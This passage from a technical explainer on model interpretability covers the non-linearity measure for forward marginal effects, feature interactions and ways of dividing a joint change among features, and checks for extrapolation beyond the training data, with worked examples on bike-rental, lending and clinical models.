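For f(x) = x², the gap between prediction and line is −h²·t(1 − t), so the curve always sags below the line. The two integrals are

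(I) = h⁴/30

(II) = h²·(x²/3 + xh/3 + 4h²/45)

and therefore

NLM = 1 − 3h²/(30x² + 30xh + 8h²)

The table compares this score with what happens when the analyst takes only half the step.

| Start x | Step h | Forward difference | Half of it | True effect of half the step | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 10 | 160 | 80 | 55 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
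| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −5 |

For a step starting at x = 0, the NLM is 0.625 whatever the step's length, because a longer step multiplies both integrals by the same factor. From x = −0.5, the prediction falls to zero and then rises back to its starting value. The forward difference is therefore zero, but the NLM of −5 shows that the prediction changed along the step.

The NLM measures how much the curve bends relative to how much the prediction varies along the step. Adding 10x to the function doesn't change the gap between the curve and the line, which is at most 0.25 for a step of 1. But the prediction then rises by 10 between −0.5 and 0.5, and the NLM rises from −5 to 0.996. An analyst who cares about the absolute size of the error should also report the largest gap, in rentals or percentage points.

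For the sine curve f(x) = 5·sin(2x), starting from x = 1, the NLM is 0.94 for a step of 0.5, −0.58 for a step of 2, −2.05 for a step of 3, and −1.65 for a step of π. Scholbeck and colleagues use the step of 2 as their example of a difference that supports no conclusion about shorter steps. For negative x, their test function is f(x) = x, so a step of 2 from x = −3 has an NLM of 1, and a step of 1 gives exactly half the effect.

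They repeated the exercise with a support vector machine trained on noisy data from the same function. The fitted model was curved in places where the original function is straight, and the NLM values changed accordingly. A low score can come from noise the model has picked up, so it isn't evidence that the real relationship is curved.

### A single jump

In a decision tree the prediction doesn't bend, it jumps. Suppose it makes one jump of size J at a fraction s of the way along the step. Before the jump, the prediction falls behind the line, and after it the prediction is ahead. The integrals are

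(I) = J²·[s³ + (1 − s)³]/3

(II) = J²·s(1 − s)

The size of the jump cancels, leaving

NLM = 2 − 1/[3s(1 − s)]

A single jump halfway along the step gives a score of 2/3, the highest possible for a single jump. A jump a tenth of the way along gives about −1.7. The score is negative whenever the jump comes in the first or last 21 percent of the step.

In the small tree, raising the temperature by 5 °C adds 1,500 predicted rentals on each of three days, with temperatures of 7.5 °C, 8 °C and 9.5 °C. Each step crosses the split at 10 °C. The NLMs are 0.67, 0.61 and −1.70. They differ, even though the forward difference is the same, because the split lies at a different fraction of each step.

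Several jumps in the same direction can approximate a straight line. If a step crosses n equal jumps, evenly spaced with half that spacing before the first and after the last, the NLM is 1 − 1/(n² + 2). This gives 0.83 for two jumps, 0.91 for three and 0.99 for ten. A random forest with many small splits along the step can therefore have an NLM close to 1, even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

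Similar scores can come from different kinds of departure. The 8 °C day, which has one abrupt jump, scores 0.61, and x² from zero, which is a smooth curve, scores 0.63. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the predictions along the path. When one feature changes, these predictions form a piece of the individual curve. When several features change, the analyst can still plot P(t) against t, because the path is always one-dimensional.

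### Zero differences and flat paths

If the forward difference is zero, the line L is flat at the height of the original prediction. The squared gap to any flat line equals the squared gap to the mean plus the squared distance between that line and the mean:

(I) = (II) + [M − f(x)]²

Dividing by (II) gives

NLM = −[M − f(x)]²/(II)

If the difference is zero but the prediction varies along the way, the NLM can't be positive. It is 0 only if the mean prediction along the path equals the original prediction, as it does when the sine curve starts from a zero crossing and completes a full cycle.

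If the prediction doesn't vary at all, both integrals are zero and the NLM is 0/0, which is undefined. A flat path is perfectly linear in the ordinary sense, and an analyst could reasonably report it as such, but doing so requires a separate rule.

According to the source file *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*, the fmeffects package leaves the NLM blank for every case with a forward difference of exactly zero and drops that case from the average. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but it also discards cases like x² from −0.5 to 0.5, where the prediction goes down and comes back up. Exact zeros are common with trees, where a blank may mean either that the prediction stayed constant along the step or that two jumps cancelled. Computing a few predictions along the step usually shows which happened.

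### Changes to the model that leave the score alone

Terms that involve only unmoved features cancel out of both the forward difference and the NLM. Such a term adds a constant amount to the prediction, because the unmoved features stay fixed along the path. It shifts the predictions, the line and the mean by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

Multiplication works in a similar way. If the prediction is b times as large, where b depends only on unmoved features and isn't zero, then every gap is b times as large and both integrals grow by b². The ratio stays the same. Together,

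NLM of a + b·f = NLM of f, for b ≠ 0

Moving x₁ from 1 to 3 gives an NLM of −0.58 for both sin(x₁) + x₂ and sin(x₁) · x₂. The forward difference of the product changes with x₂, but the NLM stays the same for every x₂ except 0, where it is undefined because the prediction is constant along the path. For the sum, the NLM is the same at every value of x₂.

The NLM therefore doesn't depend on the units of the prediction, so a risk model has the same NLM in percent as in fractions. A nonlinear change of scale does affect it. Williams's logistic regression is exactly linear in age on the log-odds scale, with an NLM of 1, but on the probability scale the step from 60 to 70 has an NLM of about 0.98. The analyst chooses between log odds and probability and should report that choice with the score.

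### Estimating the integrals

For a black box, nobody can solve the integrals by hand, so software estimates them from predictions at a few points. Löwe and colleagues use Simpson's 3/8 rule, which draws a cubic curve through four equally spaced points and takes the area under it. For any function g on the path, this gives

∫₀¹ g(t) dt ≈ [g(0) + 3g(1/3) + 3g(2/3) + g(1)]/8

For x² with a step from 1 to 2, the four predictions are 1, 1.78, 2.78 and 4, and the line passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared gaps are 0, 0.049, 0.049 and 0, so the estimate of (I) is 0.037. The mean is 2.33 and the estimate of (II) is 0.759. The estimated NLM is therefore 0.951, compared with an exact value of 0.956.

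Four points aren't always enough. For the step from −0.5 to 0.5, the same rule gives −3 instead of −5. For a single jump, it gives 0.67 if the jump falls in the middle third of the step and −0.90 otherwise. The 9.5 °C day would get −0.90 instead of −1.70. The rule would also miss a ripple that repeats exactly three times along the step, because the ripple passes through the line at all four points.

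The remedy is to cut the path into n equal intervals and apply the rule to each. The package's main function, *fme*, uses one interval by default, according to its manual page. More intervals make the estimate more accurate and the calculation slower. The method needs predictions at 3n + 1 points, two of which are already available from the forward difference, so each case takes 3n − 1 extra model runs. That is 2 extra runs with one interval and 299 with a hundred. For 682 days of bike data, the totals are 1,364 and about 204,000. The package exceeds this minimum because it repeats some predictions instead of storing them.

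For a single explanation, a few hundred predictions from a random forest take little time, so there is no good reason to keep the default number of intervals. A sensible check is to double the number until the score stops changing. If each prediction costs money or takes a minute, however, computing the NLM can take far more money or time than computing the effect it describes.

### Looking for steps with an even effect

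The analyst can also use the NLM to help choose a step, by trying many steps from the same observed point and keeping those with an NLM above a threshold. In an early version of the paper, Scholbeck and colleagues suggested finding the largest changes in a patient's age and weight that still have a roughly linear effect on predicted risk, for example with an NLM of at least 0.9. They later named the resulting set of steps a local linear trust region.

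For x² starting from x = 1, the formula gives the exact region, which covers all steps from −0.67 to 2.03. The analyst can step much further up than down, because the curve flattens as x approaches zero and then starts to rise again.

Scholbeck and colleagues computed the NLM for each step size they tried on the Portuguese wine with 10.7 percent alcohol, and greyed out the steps that scored below 0.9. Some joint changes in alcohol and pH also scored at least 0.9. For any step with such a score, a reader can scale the reported effect down to a smaller change with some confidence. The greyed-out differences are just as exact, but each applies only to its own step.

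A trust region may have gaps, because passing at a long step doesn't guarantee that shorter steps pass. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has an NLM above 0.998 for a step of 1 from zero, since its ripple is tiny compared with the overall rise. A step of 0.00314 from the same point covers half a period of the ripple and has an NLM of −3.9.

### How high is high enough

Scholbeck and colleagues always treat the effect as non-linear when the value is below 0, and leave values between 0 and 1 to judgement. They describe 0.9 as a very high threshold that leaves a margin of safety, but acknowledge that this choice is debatable.

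The x² example suggests that the margin is smaller than it sounds. A step of 2.03 from x = 1 just passes and raises the output by about 8.2. A reader would therefore expect half the step to add 4.1, but it adds 3.1, so that estimate is a third too high.

A rough conversion makes the threshold easier to judge. When the path is close to the line, the typical gap between the two is about

|FME|·√[(1 − NLM)/12]

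With an NLM of 0.9, predictions along the step typically deviate from the straight line by 9 percent of the full effect. With an NLM of 0.99, the deviation is 3 percent. If the forward difference were 2,699 rentals, an NLM of 0.9 would mean a typical deviation of about 250 rentals. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bike company wants to do with the number, so it makes more sense to decide how much error is tolerable and calculate the threshold from that than to use 0.9 everywhere.

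The threshold hardly matters if nobody intends to scale the effect down. A company that asks about a five-degree change needs the five-degree difference, and a low NLM then means only that this difference shouldn't be quoted per degree.

### The bike model's average score

Löwe and colleagues computed the NLM for their forest model of bike rentals, raising the temperature by 5 °C and lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points at the same time. The average NLM was 0.36, and they conclude that the straight line describes the effect poorly on average. Their plots show that the effect is nearly linear on some days and strongly non-linear on others, and they suggest that an analyst could concentrate on days with an NLM of at least 0.9.

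The average is an unreliable summary because the score can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Nine days at 0.95 and one at −5 would also average about 0.36. The share of days scoring above a chosen threshold would be more informative. The published code also doesn't set the number of intervals, so the average presumably rests on four predictions per day, which is coarse for a forest.

Published averages also differ in how they treat negative scores. Löwe and colleagues count negative scores as zero in their plot for a three-feature change, but the summary their software prints uses the raw values. Scholbeck and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero in their ten-feature simulation, where the NLM correctly showed strong linearity for the two features with linear effects. For a feature with a U-shaped effect, the NLM was high far from the bottom of the U and low close to it,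 as the formula for x² predicts.

### All features move in proportion

With several features, the path changes them all in proportion. A high NLM for the joint step in temperature and humidity means that 2.5 °C more and 5 points less humidity would give about half the effect. It provides no information about 5 °C more with only 5 points less humidity, because that combination isn't on the path. In the early version of their paper, Scholbeck and colleagues call the assumption of proportional changes "somewhat restrictive", but defend it because it makes the line unique and easy to compute. Löwe and colleagues list it among the method's limitations.

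The restriction can hide a good deal. Take

f = x₁ + x₁² − x₂²

and raise both features from 0 to 1. Along the path the two squares cancel, the prediction rises exactly in line with t, and the NLM is 1. Raising x₁ alone gives 0.90, and raising x₂ alone gives 0.63. If x₁ goes half of its step while x₂ goes all the way, the prediction falls by 0.25, although the full joint step raises it by 1. An analyst who expects the features to change at different rates should compute the forward difference for those particular combinations instead of relying on the joint score.

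The points along the path also have to be meaningful cases. A categorical change, such as from misty weather to rain, has no intermediate values, so the NLM exists only for numerical features. Even for a numerical feature, the intermediate values may not make sense. If a flat gains one room, the path runs through flats with 2.3 and 2.7 rooms. The model will return a prediction for each of them, but a low NLM is then based on predictions that nobody will need.

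## Choosing which features to move, together or one at a time

A step has a direction as well as a length. The direction depends on which features move, whether each one goes up or down, and the proportions between their changes. If a step raises the temperature by 5 °C and lowers humidity by 10 percentage points, halving both changes keeps the same direction, but halving only the humidity change gives a different one.

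Even if the analyst ignores the relative sizes of the changes, three numerical features that can each rise, fall or stay the same allow 26 directions, and ten features allow 59,048. Most people start by moving one feature at a time, usually upwards. This is a reasonable start, but it can mislead them about what happens when a feature goes down or when several features move together.

### Up and down are not mirror images

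For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a step of +1 raises the output by 3, while a step of −1 lowers it by only 1. On a straight line the two differences would cancel. Here they add up to 2, and in general they add up to

f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x)

For a smooth function and a short step h, this sum is close to h² times the second derivative f″, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the sum.

In Williams's logistic regression, adding ten years raises the 60-year-old's predicted risk of diabetes by 4.6 percentage points, but subtracting ten years lowers it by only 2.7. Reversing the sign of the first number to estimate the effect of being ten years younger would therefore overstate the reduction by about two thirds. The effects can be even more lopsided in trees. In the small tree with its first split at 10 °C, raising the temperature of an 8 °C day by five degrees adds 1,500 rentals to the prediction,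 while lowering it by five degrees changes nothing.

Moving from x = 2 back to x = 1 lowers x² by 3, which exactly cancels the increase from moving from 1 to 2. But this is the forward difference for a different case, one observed at x = 2. If a patient might either gain or lose weight, the explanation should include both an increase and a decrease from the observed weight, which takes one extra run of the model.

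### Features that can stand in for each other

Suppose a lending model scores each applicant by the better of two facts, income and savings:

f = max(x₁, x₂)

An applicant with income and savings both equal to 1 has a score of 1. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the score unchanged, because the other still gives a score of 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 1. An analyst who lowers one feature at a time gets two differences of zero and could easily conclude that the model uses neither feature. The sign of the change matters here too, because raising either feature to 2 raises the score by 1.

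Trained models can behave this way when two features carry much the same information. In a forest, either season or temperature can indicate a winter's day, so changing only one may leave many of the trees' predictions unchanged.

With more features, even moving them in pairs may not change the output. In *Interactions and computer experiments*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti compare two functions of five features. One outputs 1 if any feature reaches 0.5, and the other outputs 1 only if all five do. Every feature starts at 0.4, and moving a feature raises it to 0.6. In the "any" function, moving a single feature adds 1 to the output, and moving all five also adds just 1. In the "all" function, moving fewer than five features adds nothing, and moving all five adds 1.

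Both functions are flat except where a feature crosses 0.5, so a test based on derivatives detects no interaction in either. A finite step detects the interaction, but only if the step crosses 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that an analyst who moved all five features from 0.3 to 0.4 would still find no interaction.

### Measuring what separate moves leave out

To find out whether two changes add up, the analyst needs four predictions: one for the case as observed, one after each separate change, and one after both. The interaction difference is

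I = f(x + h₁ + h₂) − f(x + h₁) − f(x + h₂) + f(x)

where h₁ moves only the first feature and h₂ only the second. This equals the joint forward difference minus the two separate ones. It is also the amount by which the effect of one change grows or shrinks once the other has happened. For the lending model with both facts set to 0, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

The table shows the result for f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with each feature going up or down by 1.

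| Steps | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both together | Interaction difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With steps of (1, −1), the separate effects add up to zero, but the joint change lowers the output by 1. For this function, the interaction difference is h₁·h₂, so its sign depends on the signs of the steps. Dividing it by h₁·h₂ gives 1 in all four rows, which makes it easier to compare cases whose features moved in different directions.

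Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, call a positive interaction synergistic and a negative one antagonistic. These names suit predictions of profit better than predictions of risk. If the prediction is the risk of a heart attack, a "synergistic" pair of changes leaves the patient at a higher risk than the sum of the separate effects would.

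In the clinical example from the LMU lecture slides, raising blood pressure alone has an effect of 3 percentage points, and raising LDL cholesterol as well increases the effect to 4.1 points. The extra 1.1 points are the effect of raising LDL when blood pressure has already been raised. Determining whether the two changes interact requires a fourth prediction, with only LDL raised, in addition to the predictions for the original values, for raised blood pressure, and for both changes together.

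Interaction is also different from correlation. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines two inputs as interacting when the influence of one depends on the other, which is a fact about the model rather than the data. Temperature and season are correlated in the data, but a model that only adds their effects has no interaction between them. Income and savings would interact in the lending model even if they were unrelated among applicants.

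Some interactions disappear when the analyst rescales the output. The function e^(x₁+x₂) has an interaction, but its logarithm, x₁ + x₂, has none. Similarly, a logistic regression without interaction terms has no interactions on the log-odds scale, though it can have them on the probability scale. Suppose two changes each add 0.59 to the log odds of a patient whose predicted risk is 6.4 percent. Each alone adds 4.6 percentage points, but together they add 11.8, so the interaction difference is 2.6 points on the probability scale and zero on the log-odds scale. As with the non-linearity measure, the analyst should report the scale. No strictly increasing rescaling would remove the interaction in the lending model, because three of its four predictions are equal and the fourth is lower.

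### Joint changes in the bike model

Löwe and colleagues changed several features at once in their forest model of bike rentals. The number of days varies because they excluded days that the change would have moved outside the range of the data.

| Change to each day | Average change in predicted rentals | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 5 °C higher | +307 | 683 |
| Humidity 10 points lower | +108 | 730 |
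| Both | +414 | 682 |
| Both, and wind 5 mph slower | +538 | 614 |

The first two averages add up to 415, close to the 414 for the joint change, so Löwe and colleagues conclude that there is no additional interaction on average. That is probably close to the truth, but the humidity average includes 48 hot days that the joint average leaves out. If drier air added 200 rentals on those hot days, it would add only about 102 on the others, and the average interaction would be around +5 instead of −2. An analyst can avoid the problem by computing all four predictions for the same 682 days.

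Slower wind adds another 124 rentals to the joint change, about five times the 25-rental drop that the model predicts for one extra mile per hour of wind. The match is suggestive, but it compares different days and assumes that the effect of wind is proportional to the size of the change and the same in both directions.

Positive interactions on some days can cancel negative ones on others, so even an average of exactly zero wouldn't show that the changes add up on each day. For example, the ten-feature simulation that Scholbeck and colleagues used contains the term 10·sin(πx₁x₂). Raising both features by 0.1 from (0.2, 0.2) gives an interaction difference of +0.30, while the same step from (0.7, 0.7) gives −0.60. If a data set had two cases like the one at (0.2, 0.2) for every case like the one at (0.7, 0.7), the average interaction would be almost zero, even though the separate effects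 wouldn't sum to the joint effect in any case.

Löwe and colleagues describe the bike model's joint effects as highly heterogeneous, mostly positive, and largest at medium temperatures and humidity. Opposite interactions could also cancel in this forest, but the paper reports averages and joint effects without interaction differences for single days, so we can't tell whether this happens.

A model can also have hardly any interaction overall but a large interaction for a particular change. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂). When they drew both features from the same distribution, the features' separate contributions accounted for 99.9 percent of the variance in the output. But when the features change from (1, 1) to (2, 5), the output falls by 3/14, of which the interaction contributes 1/21, or more than a fifth.

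Borgonovo and colleagues propose a Mikado plot to show where interactions are positive and where they are negative. It draws a line between the start and end of each change, keeping only the changes with the largest interactions, and colours each line by the sign of the interaction after dividing by both steps. A histogram of the interaction differences is simpler and is enough to show whether a small average comes from small values or from positive and negative values that cancel. Averaging the squares also prevents cancellation but loses the sign.

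### More than two features

With three features, a joint change has three separate effects, three interactions between pairs, and possibly a remainder that appears only when all three move. The analyst finds that remainder by subtracting the separate effects and the pair interactions from the joint forward difference. The same subtraction works for larger groups. These terms are Borgonovo's finite change sensitivity indices, which date from 2010. *From Infinitesimal to Finite Changes* (Borgonovo, 2017) presents them alongside scenario analysis, which compares a model's outputs under different sets of inputs.

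The terms add up exactly to the joint forward difference. Unfortunately, n features have 2ⁿ − 1 terms, and computing them all takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, which is more than a million for twenty features. Two numbers per feature are much cheaper and often enough:

main effect of j = change from moving j alone

total effect of j = joint change − change from moving everything except j

A feature's main effect is the change in the prediction when that feature moves first, while the others keep their observed values. Its total effect is the change when it moves after all the others, which includes every interaction involving it. The difference between the two is the feature's overall interaction effect. Computing both for every feature takes at most 2n + 2 runs, or 42 for twenty features. With four or more features, this is fewer than the 2^n runs needed to test every combination.

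In the lending model, setting income and savings to 0 gives each feature a main effect of 0 and a total effect of −1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output the same because the other is enough to maintain it, but changing both lowers it by 1. In the five-feature "any" function, each main effect is 1, but each total effect is 0 because changing the other four features has already raised the output. Either measure alone can therefore miss relevant features, as main effects do in the lending model and total effects do in the "any" function.

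The total effect is also related to the difference between moving a feature up and moving it down. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if the analyst starts from the changed case and puts only feature j back, the prediction changes by minus the total effect of j, which may differ from minus its main effect. For example, if a patient loses weight, lowers their blood pressure and then regains the weight, the regain may change the prediction by a different amount than losing weight alone would have.

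An analyst can't tell from these two numbers which features interact. Testing every pair takes one more run per pair, or 190 more runs for twenty features. The analyst can reduce this number by testing only pairs of features whose main and total effects differ. This can still miss some interacting pairs, because a feature's interactions with different partners may cancel out.

### Dividing a joint change among the features

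A joint forward difference gives one number for the whole change, but people often want to know how much each feature contributed. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for business figures such as revenue or success rates. They require the contributions to add up to the total change, so the effect of any interaction between features has to be assigned to one of them or split among them.

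For f = x₁·x₂², moving both features from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Moving either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the whole change is due to interaction. The table shows four ways to divide this change.

| Rule | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Move x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Move x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrate slopes along the straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |

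Moving the features in sequence gives all the credit to whichever feature goes last. Averaging each feature's credit over all possible orders removes this dependence on order and gives the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

The last row moves both features at the same pace, so that x₁ = x₂ = t as t goes from 0 to 1. At each moment it credits each feature with its slope times its tiny movement. The slope for x₁ is x₂² = t² and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which gives

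∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, uses this calculation. It gives x₂ more credit because squaring makes the output more sensitive to proportional changes in x₂.

Other paths divide the forward difference differently. If x₁ = t² and x₂ = t, so that x₁ lags behind x₂, the same integration gives each feature a credit of 1/2. If x₁ = tᵃ and x₂ = tᵇ, the credit to x₁ is a/(a + 2b), which can be anything between 0 and 1. The credits add up to the same forward difference on every path, so the total gives no reason to prefer one path over another.

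One can still argue for the Shapley value because it is the only division with four properties listed by Zhou and colleagues: the shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the outcome gets nothing, features with identical contributions get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the separate shares. In the example, x₁ and x₂ have identical effects on the model's outputs at the four corners, so the equal-shares property requires a split of 1/2 each. The straight-line method also uses the outputs inside the square, where the two features have different effects. Which division is better depends on whether these intermediate cases matter to the person asking.

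Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the Shapley value for a finite change splits every interaction equally among the features involved:

share of j = main effect + ½·(pair interactions with j) + ⅓·(three-way interactions with j) + …

For two features, each share lies halfway between the main effect and the total effect. In the lending model, income and savings each get −1/2 point. The calculation needs only predictions at the corners, so it works for forests, while integrating a forest's slopes almost always gives zero. For very short steps in a smooth model, each share approaches the slope times the step, and the differences between the methods disappear.

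A drawback of equal splitting is that the shares depend on how the analyst counts the features. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1, each feature gets 1/3. If the analyst treats x₁ and x₂ as one combined feature, the pair and x₃ each get 1/2, even though the model is the same. Scholbeck and colleagues note that sensitivity analysts have worked on grouping inputs for decades, while machine-learning researchers took it up only recently.

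An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. One data centre goes from 40 successful requests out of 50 to 45 out of 50, and another goes from 10 out of 20 to 55 out of 100. Both success rates improve, but the overall rate falls from 71.4 to 66.7 percent because the weaker centre now handles most of the traffic. Zhou and colleagues divide such a change among the counts for each centre. A simpler division uses two drivers, the centres' success rates and their traffic. Changing only the success rates raises the overall rate by 8.6 points, and changing only the traffic lowers it by 11.4. The remaining −1.9 points of the overall change are the interaction. The success rates therefore contribute 8.6 points if they are changed first and 6.7 if they are changed second, and their Shapley value is the average, 7.6.

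Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, proposes another exact division for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small trees. The method compares two cases tree by tree. If they end up in different leaves, it assigns that tree's whole difference to the feature where their paths first split. In one example, a rejected loan applicant scores 2.734 lower in log odds than an accepted one. The method assigns 2.260 of that gap to the share of available credit already in use, but changing that feature alone raises the rejected applicant's score by only 1.110. Luzio attributes the mismatch to interactions between features. Changing each of the five features in the table on its own gives score changes that add up to about 1.52, well short of the full gap.

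The arithmetic is exact, but crediting the first split is a convention. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if both x₁ and x₂ are high, and both features move from low to high. If the tree checks x₁ first, the rule assigns the whole change in output to x₁. A tree that checks x₂ first makes identical predictions, but the rule then assigns the whole change to x₂. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing predictions among features: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

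With only two or three features, the analyst often doesn't need to divide the joint effect among them. "Five degrees more adds 300 rentals, drier air adds 100, and both together add 450" is a complete explanation, and it shows the extra 50 without assigning it to either feature. If someone needs shares, for instance to allocate a budget, the analyst should name the rule used to calculate them. Shares also shouldn't be used as advice, because the credit-use feature's share of 2.260 is more than twice what the applicant would gain from changing that feature alone.

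### Choosing the proportions

The question being asked is again the best guide to which features to move. If a forecaster expects tomorrow to be 5 °C warmer and 10 points less humid, the company should move both features by those amounts. If a clinic is considering a treatment that typically lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg and LDL by 15 mg/dL, it should move the two features in that ratio. If the company is asking only about temperature, it should move only that feature.

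Without such a question, the analyst can move every feature by one standard deviation, or by the same fraction of its interquartile range. This sets the relative sizes of the changes but not their signs, so two features can still be moved together in four ways.

The direction in which the prediction rises fastest depends on the units of the features as well as on the model. For the linear model that adds 0.5 points of risk per year of age and 0.2 per mmHg of blood pressure, the steepest direction in those units is 5 years for every 2 mmHg. If the analyst first divides each feature by its standard deviation, say 15 years and 20 mmHg, the steepest direction becomes about 2.8 years for every 2 mmHg, which is equally correct but uses a different definition of distance.

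The proportions can also come from the data. If recorded days that are 1 °C warmer tend to have humidity 0.8 points lower, a matching step raises temperature by 5 °C and lowers humidity by 4 points. The pattern should come from cases similar to the one being explained, because humidity may vary with temperature differently within a summer week than over a whole year. Such a pattern shows only which values tend to occur together, so it doesn't establish that changing one feature would change the other.

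The analyst can also use the difference between two recorded cases as the step, as Luzio does with the accepted applicant. If the analyst moves every feature in which the two cases differ, the changed point is a recorded case. Moving only some of them may produce a combination that nobody has recorded.

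## Keeping the changed case realistic and reading it causally

A trained model returns a prediction for any feature values the analyst enters, including a winter day at 30 °C that nobody has ever recorded. The forward difference for that change is exact, but it describes only the model. Most readers want it to tell them about the data or the world as well, and a sentence such as "five degrees more adds 2,699 rentals" can make three different claims:

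| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The forest's prediction for this day rises by 2,699 | A correct subtraction |
| Days like this one have about 2,699 more rentals at 13 °C than at 8 °C | Also enough recorded days near both points, and a forest that fits them well |
| Warming this day by 5 °C would bring about 2,699 more rentals | Also that the forest accounts for everything else that sets warmer days apart |

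To make the second claim, an analyst has to check the changed case against the data. The third claim also requires some knowledge of how the features affect each other and the outcome.

### A step that leaves the data

Scholbeck and colleagues use a simulation to show what can go wrong. They drew values of x evenly from −5 to 5, set y to x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and trained a random forest to predict y. Then they raised x by 1 for every case. When x was above 4, this took it past 5, where the forest had no training data. The differences for these cases are irregular, and the researchers advise against interpreting them.

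The way trees predict explains why. Raising x by 1 should change x² by 2x + 1, which keeps growing as x grows. But a tree gives every value beyond its last split the same prediction, so the forest's curve goes flat near the edge of the data. Suppose it follows x² up to 5 and then stays at 25:

| Start x | Change in x² | Change in the forest's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
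| 4.5 | 10 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |

The effect shrinks to zero where it should be largest. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) found the same weakness in random forests and in extreme gradient boosting, another tree method, on an artificial two-column data set. A regression with an x² term would extrapolate correctly here only because its formula happens to match the one that generated the data. The non-linearity measure is no safeguard either, because a plain linear regression scores 1 however large the step is.

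### Checking the range of each feature

The simplest check is whether each feature of the changed case lies within the range observed in the training data. Together these ranges form a box, and the fmeffects package can leave out any case that a step moves outside it. The check takes very little computation and would detect every step past 5 in the simulation.

However, the box does not account for how features vary together. Suppose two features run from 0 to 1, and the recorded cases fill a diagonal band in which the two never differ by more than 0.2. The band covers 36 percent of the box, and the rest is empty. Raising the first feature of a case at (0.3, 0.3) by 0.5 moves it to (0.8, 0.3), which is inside the box but far from any recorded case.

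Every category occurs somewhere in the data, so a switch between categories always passes a check for unobserved values, even when it creates an impossible combination. In the bike data, a working day is by definition neither a weekend day nor a holiday. Löwe and colleagues report that switching days to a holiday lowers predicted rentals by 133 on average, over 710 days. The switch changes only the holiday entry, so the 500 working days among them become both holidays and working days. The average includes the forest's predictions for these impossible days. The analyst can fix this by changing both entries together. Switching July days to winter is harder to fix, because those days keep their July temperatures.

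### Looking for empty regions inside the box

The convex hull is a tighter boundary. It contains the recorded cases and every weighted average of them, so with two features its edge looks like a string pulled tight around the data. In the band example, the hull excludes both empty corners. King and Zeng defined extrapolation in 2006 as predicting outside this hull. Linear programming can test whether a point lies inside without constructing the hull.

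The hull can still contain large gaps. If the recorded cases form a ring, the hull includes the middle of the ring, where there are no cases at all. With many features, both the box and the hull can also be too strict. Take 100 recorded cases with 50 independent features. A new case from the same source has a 2 in 101 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one feature, so its chance of doing so in at least one of them is

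1 − (99/101)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.63

About two thirds of ordinary new cases would therefore fail the box check. They would also fail the hull check, because the hull lies inside the box.

Outlier scores measure how crowded a point's neighbourhood is. One of them, the local outlier probability, uses the nearest recorded cases to give each point a score from 0 to 1. Such scores can find gaps that the hull misses, but Scholbeck and colleagues point out that such methods often assume the data form clusters. Any score based on distance also needs a rule for comparing a degree of temperature with a percentage point of humidity, and changing the rule can change which cases count as neighbours.

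In a forest, the closeness of two cases can be measured by how often they end up in the same leaf across the trees. This measure depends only on the splits, so the features' units don't affect it. If a changed case rarely shares a leaf with any training case, the forest was trained on few similar cases.

### Hooker's risk score

In 2004 Hooker proposed comparing the data with an even spread of points. Let P(x) be the density of the training data at a point x, and U(x) the density of points spread evenly over the box. The extrapolation risk is

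R(x) = U(x) / [U(x) + P(x)]

Points outside the box get a risk of 1. For one feature with a range of 10, U is 0.1 everywhere. The risk is 0.25 where the data are dense (P = 0.3) and 0.8 where they are sparse (P = 0.025). A risk above 0.5 means the data are thinner at that point than an even spread would be, and the point counts as extrapolation under Hooker's test.

A classifier can estimate the risk R even though P is not known exactly. The analyst generates as many evenly spread artificial points as there are real cases and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at x is artificial is U/(U + P), which equals R, so the classifier's predicted probability is an estimate of R. This estimate can detect empty corners and rings, as well as gaps in combinations of many features.

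As features are added, the artificial points soon become too few to cover the box. Splitting each of ten features in half gives 1,024 blocks, so 731 artificial points would leave some blocks empty. Hooker's solution, a kind of classification tree called CERT, replaces the sampled points with the number expected from a region's volume. If a region takes up a quarter of the box and there are 731 real cases, CERT uses 183 as the number of artificial points there. With 20 real cases in the region, the risk is 183/203, or 0.90.

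The score has weaknesses that follow from its formula:

- In the x² simulation the data are themselves evenly spread, so P = U and the risk is 0.5 throughout the range. A fitted classifier would flag some of these cases and pass others more or less at random.
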